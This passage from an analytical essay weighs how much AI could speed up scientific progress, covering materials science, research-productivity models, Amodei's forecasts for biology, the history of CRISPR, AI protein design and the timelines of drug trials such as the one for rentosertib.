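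Frequent feedback probably also helps adoption. Forecasters can run a new model alongside the old ones and compare errors daily before relying on it.

### Materials science and experimental physics

Materials scientists also have an archive, but they can't use it to determine whether a new material will work. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid electrolytes, which carry charged particles through a battery. A good one must conduct well, remain stable where it touches other parts and be practical to manufacture, and no single calculation covers all three. AI systems have generated millions of candidate crystal structures in days, so the field is short of samples and measurements.

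In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The team chooses six to make but can book time on the instrument to measure only two. If the agents proposed 100,000 compositions, the team would still measure two, so it would gain only if those two were better choices.

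AI can improve such choices, at least modestly. In *Scaling Science*, Ding (2026) reports that the model trained on unpublished failures in making crystals recommended conditions that worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for conditions that people chose. The same number of experiments therefore gave 14 percent more successes.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that had reported a much larger effect, and asked for its withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, claimed that an AI tool introduced for 1,018 scientists at a large company led them to discover 44 percent more materials and file 39 percent more patents. Acemoglu and his fellow MIT economist David Autor had praised the paper.

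The company was anonymous, so outside readers couldn't check the data. The figures also matched what many people already expected, which may have made readers less suspicious. The paper can't be used as evidence either way, and estimates of AI's effect on research need other support if they relied on it.

Experimental physics depends even more on equipment. Time on particle accelerators and telescopes is limited, and DeBardeleben notes that researchers may also have to prepare a specimen and pass a safety review before taking a measurement. Simulations can rule out poor experiments in advance, but researchers have to test the simulations against real measurements before trusting them. Researchers also have to wait for some events to happen, such as nearby supernovae. People last clearly saw a supernova in our own galaxy in 1604.

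### What becomes scarce

DeBardeleben calls the general pattern a "scarcity inversion". When reasoning is plentiful, progress depends on choosing worthwhile questions, gaining access to the physical world and working out what the evidence supports. It also depends on institutions that can take responsibility for decisions, such as whether to allow a risky experiment.

Fields whose work can be done entirely on a computer should therefore change first, and one table of mathematical records suggests that they have. It lists the largest known networks for 126 combinations of limits on how many links each point may have and how many steps apart any two points may be. Between January and early October 2026, researchers replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the 126 entries. DeBardeleben cautions that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause.

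Choosing questions is difficult partly because projects that look good individually can all depend on the same false assumption. DeBardeleben recommends keeping some instrument time for experiments that could overturn a programme's main assumptions. AI may already be narrowing the questions that scientists ask. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent. Some of the difference in output may be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

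DeBardeleben accepts the objection that AI should make choosing and validating easier too, since both are forms of reasoning, but answers that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. This answer is convincing for materials science and experimental physics, but weaker for mathematics, where AI can in principle do every step except decide what people care about. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose facilities would become more valuable if the argument is right.

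### Strain on reviewers, and AI as a reviewer

Researchers already submit papers faster than people can assess them. In October 2026 arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its managers explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

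STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 papers for 2027, up from about 800 for each of its two previous editions, despite a new limit of five per author. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now publishes submissions under their authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

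Even an expert can verify a proof without understanding it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes an AI proof that began where his own work had stopped. He writes that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but he couldn't see why anyone would have tried that approach. Without that understanding, other researchers will find it harder to use the method on new problems.

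AI can take over part of this work. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) supervised AI agents that turned a major proof in quantum computing into 126,367 lines of checked Lean code. This took 63 days, whereas comparable projects have taken specialist teams years. The work also corrected errors in the published proof and strengthened its main result.

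AI can check ordinary written proofs too, though less reliably. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking system Liu's group helped develop, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. In another case, three leading AI systems found no error in a paper over 12 rounds of review, and OSVerify then found one. A favourable report from a single AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct.

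AI can also help people understand new results. For *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, a mathematician used AI to summarise the arguments and explain the number theory, then worked out a simpler account that relies on less of it. AI's weakest skill in this area is still choosing what to study. DeBardeleben cites a test in which AI systems ranked scientific hypotheses, and even the best method was far from reliable.

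### Why ten times the research would not bring ten times the progress

Even if AI could do every step of research, new ideas might keep getting harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much progress a given amount of research produces:

research productivity = growth rate of productivity / number of effective researchers

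Research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep output per person growing at the same rate, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) explains. By the 2010s, for example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

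The finding implies that a sudden increase in research effort brings a burst of progress that then fades. Suppose research gets harder because scientists use up the easier ideas, so that every 13 years' worth of progress doubles the effort that the next year's worth requires. If AI multiplies research effort by *m*, compared with what it would otherwise have been, the progress made in ten years is:

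years of ordinary progress = 13 × log₂(1 + 0.704*m*)

The figure 0.704 is 2^(10/13) − 1, which makes the formula give exactly ten years of progress when *m* is 1.

| Research effort compared with normal | Ordinary years of progress made in ten years |
|---|---|
| Same | 10 |
| 10 times | 39 |
| 100 times | 80 |
| 1,000 times | 123 |

With ten times the effort, the first year would bring about eight years' worth of progress and the tenth only about two.

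The calculation optimistically assumes that AI adds to every kind of research effort, including experiments, and that the extra researchers never duplicate each other's work. The foundation's article predicts that the returns to additional AI researchers will shrink further without a major technological breakthrough. But the 13-year figure comes from human research, and AI may find ideas that people have overlooked, as it did with the unit distance problem. The figure is also an average for the whole economy, so individual sciences could do much better or worse.

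On these assumptions, 50 years of progress in ten would take about 19 times the normal research effort, and 100 years in ten would take about 290 times.

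## Could a century of biology be done in ten years?

Biologists have to test most of their ideas on living things, so abundant AI reasoning should help them less than it helps mathematicians. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years therefore depends on his claim that ingenuity matters more than time or money for the most important discoveries.

### The argument in steps

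Many biologists think AI can analyse data but can't produce more data or improve its quality. Amodei replies that he doesn't mean a tool for analysis. He means a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing new methods. His argument has six steps:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most are ways to measure living things or change them precisely, such as genome sequencing and gene editing.
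2. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests skill, not luck.
3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier.
4. Many began as small or neglected projects, so large budgets weren't decisive.
5. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue many at the same time.
6. Hundreds more are therefore probably waiting, and enough talented researchers could find them at least ten times as fast.

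Even if all six steps are right, biology as a whole might not advance ten times as fast. Suppose major discoveries drive half of progress and AI makes only those discoveries ten times as frequent. Biology then advances 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), which gives 55 years of progress in ten. If major discoveries drive 80 percent of progress, biology advances 8.2 times as fast. Amodei gets the full factor of ten by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries, but it often follows slowly. For example, the first CRISPR medicine won approval in 2023, 11 years after researchers built the editing tool.

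### Why he stops at tenfold

Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because too many things would have to work the first time. Experiments and new equipment take a minimum amount of time, and researchers have to repeat the process a minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, since many projects could run at once.

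The delay before each project succeeds matters a great deal over only ten years. Suppose biologists make one major discovery a year, and AI lets them start ten times as many projects without making any single project faster. For delays of up to ten years, the number of discoveries in the first ten years is:

discoveries = delay + 10 × (10 − delay)

| Years from starting a project to a working tool | Discoveries in ten years |
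|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 82 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 28 |
| 10 | 10 |

With an eight-year delay, the decade brings 28 years' worth of discoveries instead of 100. AI could do better by finishing projects people have already begun. Otherwise it has to make each project much shorter as well as start more of them.

### The extension to neuroscience

Amodei applies the same reasoning to neuroscience, which also advances through a few new tools. Optogenetics, for example, makes neurons fire when light shines on them, and expansion microscopy swells tissue so that fine details become visible. He expects progress from drugs and genetics, tools that record or control many neurons, ideas borrowed from AI, and better behavioural therapy, perhaps with an AI coach.

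The third direction is specific to neuroscience. Researchers can inspect and experiment on an artificial neural network far more easily than a living brain. Amodei mentions one computational mechanism that researchers found in AI systems and others later found in mice.

He guesses that the four together would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years even without AI, and therefore within five to ten years with it. His case here is weaker than his case for cancer, where he can point to decades of falling death rates. He offers no similar trend for depression or schizophrenia, and says he isn't an expert in psychiatric disease. He also expects conditions that involve the brain's structure, such as some intellectual disabilities, to be harder to treat.

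### What held CRISPR back?

CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a discovery that could have come sooner. He attributes the 25-year wait for gene editing to people not realising what they had, but the history shows several different causes of delay:

| Period | What researchers did | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2003 | Noticed odd DNA repeats in one bacterium, then in many microbes | Too few genomes to compare |
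| 2003–2005 | Matched the DNA between the repeats to viruses, and inferred that CRISPR was an immune system | Journals rejected the idea |
| 2005–2008 | Showed that CRISPR protects bacteria, and that RNA guides it to matching DNA | Laboratory work |
| 2008–2012 | Found the remaining parts and programmed an enzyme to cut chosen DNA | Laboratory work |

For most of the first 16 years, extra intelligence would have helped little. Scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium only in 1995, and nobody could have found the match to viruses until databases held enough viral DNA. An AI system that checked every new sequence might have found the match somewhat earlier, but not in 1987.

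The next two years fit Amodei's account better. Francisco Mojica, the Spanish microbiologist who found the match, needed about 18 months and several attempts to get his paper published. Amodei notes that other discoveries, including mRNA vaccines, have been delayed because scientists didn't support promising ideas.

The idea of using CRISPR as a tool also came earlier than he implies. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer pointed out that a system for destroying chosen DNA could be useful outside bacteria. Nobody could build such a tool yet, partly because a second RNA molecule that the cutting enzyme needs was unknown until 2011. Only a few groups worked on CRISPR then, so more researchers would probably have shortened this stage, but they would have needed laboratories as well as ideas.

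### Two other methods

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which makes millions of copies of a chosen piece of DNA, is a better example of missing insight. Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983, but biochemists had known of enzymes that copy DNA since the 1950s. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) recounts that the heat-resistant enzyme that later made PCR practical came from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring. Scientists had isolated that enzyme by 1976.

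A 1971 paper had described a similar scheme. The scheme was hard to use then, because PCR requires short pieces of DNA that match the target, and reading and making DNA were very laborious until the late 1970s. Insight alone might therefore have brought PCR forward by about five years.

Optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons, was delayed mainly by the lack of a suitable protein. In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that neuroscientists needed a way to control one type of neuron without affecting the others, and he later suggested using light. In 2003 researchers described a protein from algae that could do this, and within two years others had used it to make neurons fire. But biologists had known about another light-sensitive protein, from microbes, since the late 1970s, and nobody used it to silence neurons until 2007. Faster reasoning could have led to that use sooner, although researchers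 would also have needed a way to put the protein's gene into neurons.

These cases support a weaker version of Amodei's third step. Each discovery could have come earlier, but usually by just a few years, and only after other scientists had supplied the data or parts it depended on.

### The problem with studying only successes

Amodei's examples are all successful discoveries, which makes the path to them look clearer than it was. Biologists notice many odd patterns in DNA, and most never become useful tools. In 1990 a researcher choosing what to study had no way to know that CRISPR's repeats were worth 20 years of effort. A fair test would be to list the unexplained findings of that time and check whether anyone could have picked out the important ones.

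The same problem affects the claim about skill. Scientists who make several major discoveries may be unusually able, but a first success also brings money, students and equipment, which make a second more likely. If luck and resources explain more of this pattern than ability does, extra researchers would still make more discoveries, but they would have to run many more experiments.

The bias can also work in the other direction. Scientists may have overlooked many discoveries that they could make today, and nobody can count them. AI that reads the whole literature is well suited to finding these, so the first years of powerful AI could bring a burst of new tools based on findings already published.

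### When each experiment needs the last one's result

Suppose a project takes 20 experiments of six months each, and the result of each one determines how to design the next. The project then takes ten years, whether one laboratory works on it or 1,000 do:

minimum time = number of rounds × length of each round

| Change | Rounds | Length of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 6 months | 10 years |
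| Better planning halves the rounds | 10 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Cell models replace animals | 20 | 1 month | 20 months |
| Both | 10 | 1 month | 10 months |

Only the last row gives a tenfold speed-up. Amodei expects AI to help with both factors. He suggests that it could develop cell experiments to replace animal studies, and could learn more from a first round of experiments so that the second can concentrate on the key questions.

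Cell models are unlikely to replace every animal study, and even a few remaining ones would take up most of the project's time. If five of the 20 rounds still need animals, the project takes 45 months, more than twice as long as with cells alone.

More laboratories can save time if researchers can foresee the possible results. When an experiment has only two possible outcomes, a team can run it alongside both possible follow-ups, finishing two rounds in six months with three experiments. Running three rounds at once takes seven experiments, and running ten takes 1,023. Working three rounds at a time, the team would finish all 20 rounds in three and a half years. Cheap AI planning makes this more practical, but the team would still have to replan after an unexpected result.

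### Making the experiments themselves faster

Routine laboratory steps add to the delay. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, McCarty explains that inserting a piece of DNA into cells takes up to a week because it involves several steps that each take hours or a day. Almost every experiment in molecular biology starts with this procedure.

Growing cells also takes time. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes, while human cells divide about once a day. Growing one cell into a million takes 20 rounds of division, or about seven hours for *E. coli* and 20 days for human cells. A salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes would take about three hours. McCarty suggests switching to such organisms, or copying DNA without living cells, which could save a day or two per experiment.

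Cheaper materials would let scientists run more experiments at once. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to $0.10 in 2020 and has not fallen since. At that price, the DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300, so the DNA alone for testing 10,000 designs would cost $3 million, far more than it would cost to have an AI system propose them.

### Predicting and designing proteins

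AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, is AI's best-known success in biology. According to Fortune (2026), it solved this half-century-old problem in 2021, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Organisers of a blind contest confirmed its accuracy by comparing its predictions with structures not yet published. AlphaFold supports Amodei's view that AI can succeed where decades of human modelling fell short, but it also shows how much experimental data such a success can require.

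General AI models can now also design proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude matched or outperformed leading human experts at designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. An expert wrote one prompt, and the models then worked alone with tools and internet access. Two outside companies made and measured the proteins. The Rundown AI gives success rates of 22 to 35 percent, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent.

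A higher success rate saves some time as well as money. If a laboratory tests ten designs at once and each has a 12 percent chance of working, the batch has a 72 percent chance of containing at least one binder. If each design has a 28 percent chance, that rises to 96 percent. The average number of batches needed to find a binder falls by about a quarter, from 1.4 to 1.04.

On one target, a protein called RBX1, 40 percent of one Claude model's designs worked, compared with 3.7 percent of people's designs in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. The competition's entrants weren't necessarily leading experts, so the typical industry rate is a fairer comparison. The tests confirmed only that the designed proteins attach to their targets. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, work there and be safe.

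Claude also helped with the routine work between experiments. One model read raw files from a chemistry instrument and measured a sample's purity in 19 minutes, while the laboratory's own report took four days. Saving four days matters much less in an experiment that takes six months than in one that takes a week.

### AI's hypotheses in the laboratory

In 2025 Google tested its AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses, on a question that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had already answered but not published. The team had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days the AI ranked the right answer first, which was that the DNA spreads by using tails from different viruses. People had already done all the experiments, and the AI could draw on an earlier paper by the team that contained part of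 the answer.

In 2025, Robin, an AI system from the research organisation FutureHouse, proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People ran the experiments Robin suggested, and Robin analysed the data. In a dish, the drug helped retinal cells clear away waste, which they do poorly in the disease. The experiments did not test whether the drug helps patients.

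Both systems were useful, but neither result was a new general tool like those on Amodei's list. Robin's result came quickly partly because the drug already existed and the test on cells was short.

### The enzyme system found with Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic announced work that tests the argument more directly, because the company aimed to speed up discoveries like CRISPR. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. They found a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a row of DNA repeats like those of CRISPR. Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

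Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that people wrote the first prompt and Claude's search then ran without them. Afterwards, Anthropic's scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Amodei said Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the new finding is its arrangement with the repeats. Anthropic hasn't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what ART does for the virus. ART is now roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, when researchers had reported its repeats but didn't know their function. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study.

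Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports his claim that he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. The company replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on ART. No public evidence settles the dispute.

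The dispute affects Amodei's argument as well as who gets the credit. If Mestre is right, people had noticed the system before Claude did, and the slow part was finding out what it does. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, also said that many in the field knew of such systems. Claude's search cut the first step, finding the system, to a day, but it hasn't yet shortened later steps like those that turned CRISPR from a curious pattern into a tool.

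### Objections and replies

McCarty's main objection is that biologists know too little about cells for even a very intelligent system to reason its way to the answers. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 genes have unknown functions, and nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium. When scientists deleted an important gene, *Akt1*, in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal.

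Amodei agrees that data and complexity are major obstacles, but he expects AI to invent the measurement tools that overcome them. He and McCarty therefore disagree mostly about the order. McCarty thinks biologists need faster experiments and better data before AI can reach its full potential, while Amodei thinks AI will supply both. The results so far fit McCarty's order better, since AlphaFold relied on decades of measurements and AI has yet to produce a major new measurement method. But none of the systems behind these results was powerful AI in Amodei's sense, so the results don't rule out his view.

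Laboratory work also contains surprises that don't appear in any data. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose group took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its experiments. Rodriques concludes that people will stay closely involved until robots can notice things like an oily film on a dish. Having AI direct human technicians would help only if the technicians noticed the film and thought to report it.

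Some of the missing knowledge can be written down. When a team first used Claude to diagnose rare diseases, Claude worked very differently from a clinician. Anthropic reports that Claude performed well after the team interviewed an expert and taught it the expert's method step by step.

Physicians can be enthusiastic about AI and still expect its benefits to come mainly from prevention rather than major discoveries. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* begins with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in health care and greatly admires Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In his book *Super Agers* (2025), Topol puts much of his hope in prevention, with AI identifying people at high risk of cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's long before they have symptoms. That could improve health considerably without another discovery as important as CRISPR, so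 the improvement wouldn't be included in a count of major discoveries.

Proving that prevention works also takes a long time, because these diseases develop over decades. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let researchers see within months whether a treatment works. He concedes that even if AI made it possible within five to ten years to double the human lifespan, people might not know it by then.

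Another objection, the theme of cpwalker's essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, is that discovery depends on institutions as well as intelligence. Mojica's paper is a small example, since its idea was correct but journals at first rejected it. Amodei can reply that AI would produce too many good ideas for institutions to block them all. But reviewers already struggle with the number of papers they receive, and AI would add to it.

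## How soon could discoveries become treatments?

A new drug has to pass tests in animals and people before doctors can prescribe it, so faster discovery shortens only the first part of the wait for a cure. This is the main objection to Amodei's statement to investors in November 2026 that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

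Both critics of AI and people enthusiastic about it raised this objection. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), a scornful post about Amodei, collects many of the replies. Eric Topol called curing all these diseases in ten years impossible, as Lauterbach had. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, thought it "not likely" because so much of biology is still unknown and trials in people take so long to provide proof. He expects AI to bring steady, incremental progress. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company developing cancer drugs, thinks a realistic goal is to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV.

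Shrivastav writes in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such forecasts "complete BS". Leiden said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms and that none had independently produced a viable drug. Those firms may have used much weaker AI than the systems of late 2026.

Anthropic's founders were more careful in writing than Amodei was on video. *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their letter to investors, which says AI could bring cures "within reach". Amodei was selling shares at the time, and established drug companies have reasons to play down newcomers, so the development times and success rates of real drugs are better evidence than either side's opinion.

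### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to contribute to a disease, and look for a drug that acts on it. They test the most promising candidate in cells and animals, then in three phases of trials in people, and finally ask a regulator to approve it. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the averages for each stage from data for 2000 to 2018:

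| Stage | Purpose | People per trial | Months until the next stage | Chance of passing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Test safety and effect in cells and animals | None | 31.2 | 68.0% | $12 million |
| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose, often in healthy volunteers | 51 | 16.6 | 60.2% | $7 million |
| Phase 2 | See whether the drug seems to work in patients | 235 | 27.2 | 35.9% | $21 million |
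| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefit in more patients | 630 | 25.9 | 65.5% | $89 million |
| Review | Regulator examines the evidence | None | 16.2 | 88.3% | $3 million |

The whole route takes 117 months, or almost ten years. About one candidate in 12 becomes an approved drug (8.5 percent, from multiplying the five chances). The stages cost about $132 million for a drug that passes them all. The average cost per approved drug is $516 million when failed drugs and studies after approval are included, and $879 million when Sertkaya and colleagues also add the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

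Amodei's four diseases are harder than average:

| Disease area | Years from preclinical work to approval | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 11.0 | 4.1% |
| Brain and nervous system | 10.6 | 6.7% |
| Heart and circulation | 9.8 | 7.1% |
| Infections | 8.6 | 15.5% |
| All areas | 9.8 | 8.5% |

More recent drugs have taken even longer. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) gives a median of ten years in 2025 for the clinical stages alone, compared with about seven in the table above. Much of the difference probably arises because Sertkaya and colleagues assume that each phase starts before the previous one ends. Without that overlap, their figures would give 9.7 years. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, blames slow recruitment, long trials and gaps between trials. The gaps grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's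 *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

### A candidate designed in January 2027

Suppose an AI system designs a drug on 1 January 2027. These are the dates at the average speed from Sertkaya and colleagues, and at about the fastest speed that recent experience supports:

| Milestone | Usual speed | Fastest credible speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in patients begin | December 2030 | January 2028 |
| Decisive trials end | May 2035 | February 2031 |
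| Approval | October 2036 | November 2031 |

The fast schedule allows 12 months for preclinical work and phase 1, which is how long Insilico Medicine says they took for its drug rentosertib. The next 37 months are for a single trial that combines phases 2 and 3. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* takes that figure from a trial in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, and compares it with a typical 6.7 years for separate trials. The last 9.6 months are for review, based on the average for a cancer drug. The schedule has no pauses between stages. Each drug in the ALS trial had only about 160 participants and six months of follow-up, so the schedule suits drugs whose benefits are large and appear quickly.

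At the usual speed, approval would come about a month before Amodei's decade ends, leaving almost no time to treat anyone. If clinical work took ten years, which is IQVIA's figure, approval would come in August 2039. To be approved before the decade ends, a drug taking the usual route therefore has to exist by early 2027, while one taking the fast route could arrive as late as the end of 2031.

The schedules also limit how often researchers can learn from patients. If a first drug fails in people, the trial results may show how to design a better one. At the usual speed, phase 2 results arrive in October 2033 and those for an improved drug would follow in August 2040, so researchers get only one round of results before the end of 2036. At the fast speed they get two, in early 2031 and early 2035, and the second drug could win approval by the end of 2035.

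Small early trials could allow another round of design and testing. If each new design took a year to reach patients and a year to test in a short trial, researchers could complete three rounds by the end of 2032. The best drug could then complete the 37-month trial and a quick review by November 2036. This schedule leaves no room for delay, and a short trial may not show why a drug failed.

Companies can test many drugs at once to raise the chance that one works in the first round, but as in the laboratory, this can't replace a second round that uses the results of the first. Amodei assumed in a 2024 essay that a treatment would need only a few tries. That may be true for some cancers, but it is optimistic for Alzheimer's because researchers still disagree about its cause.

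Drugs already in trials are the most likely source of major new treatments before 2036. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025 and expects launches to stay at 70 to 80 a year through 2030, based on the drugs now in late trials and past success rates.

### Twice the success rate or twice the candidates

AI could increase the number of approved drugs by producing more candidates or better ones:

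expected approvals = number of candidates × chance that each wins approval

Doubling either the number of candidates or their chance of approval doubles the approvals, but the two changes require different amounts of money and numbers of volunteers. The table starts with 100 candidates entering phase 1, each with a 12.5 percent chance of approval. It assumes that better candidates double the success rate in phase 2, and that trials of failed drugs are as large as trials of successful ones. The costs and success rates come from Sertkaya and colleagues.

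| Change | Approvals | Trial participants | Cost of trials and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 67,000 | $3.9 billion |
| Twice as many candidates | 25 | 133,000 | $7.9 billion |
| Twice the phase 2 success rate | 25 | 103,000 | $5.9 billion |
| Both | 50 | 206,000 | $11.8 billion |

Improving the candidates is a cheaper way to get more drugs than testing more of them, because fewer patients take part in trials of drugs that don't work. However, a higher success rate doesn't always mean more drugs. If AI identified 50 of the 100 candidates as certain failures and companies dropped them, the success rate would double from 12.5 to 25 percent, but approvals would stay at 12.5. To get more drugs, companies would have to spend the savings on new candidates. Neither better candidates nor more of them would get the first of these drugs to patients sooner.

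Earlier improvements in drug discovery didn't reduce the cost of new drugs. The number of approvals per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950 after adjusting for inflation, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that the decline came despite computer-aided design and machines that screen huge numbers of compounds. Part of the reason is that a new drug has to improve on a growing list of existing ones. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and have no obvious motive to play down AI, describe an AI-designed molecule as only the start of what can be a decade of testing.

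### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Insilico used AI to identify TNIK, a protein involved in scarring, and then to generate molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from target discovery to a candidate for preclinical testing. The paper also describes a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

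In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the first test of rentosertib in patients, a phase 2a trial of 71 people in China. For 12 weeks, 17 patients took a placebo and three groups of 18 took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Patients were assigned to groups at random, and neither they nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

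The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

The difference of about 119 ml is promising, but chance could explain it. Combining the two intervals gives a rough 95 percent range of −10 to 250 ml, which includes zero. The 60 mg group also had the best result of the three, and the best result among several small groups tends to look better than it is.

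Safety is uncertain too. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg had a serious adverse event, compared with three of 17 on placebo. The disease may have caused some of these events, and Xu and colleagues found that treatment-related serious events were similarly rare in all groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping the drug.

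Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. The company plans to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year and measure how fast their lung capacity declines (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*). If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish treatment in September 2028. Regulators outside China may also ask for evidence from their own countries.

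A rival drug for the same disease shows how hard it is to predict the results of a large trial. In October 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb reported a phase 3 trial of admilparant in about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60 mg dose significantly improved lung capacity compared with placebo, but the 120 mg dose did not reach statistical significance. The company gave no figures for the size of either effect.

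### Success rates of AI-designed drugs

AI has shortened the search for drug candidates, at least at some companies. Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. That saves roughly one and a half to three years, all before the 117-month route begins.

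The drugs also seem to do well in phase 1. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Close to 90 percent of those that completed phase 1 succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically. In phase 2 the success rate was about 40 percent, which is typical.

A newer comparison, Roland's (2026) *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found the same pattern. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs from small companies passed phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies' other drugs. They passed phase 2 at about the same rate as those other drugs, and too few had finished phase 3 to compare. The sample was small, and industry-wide success rates hadn't changed.

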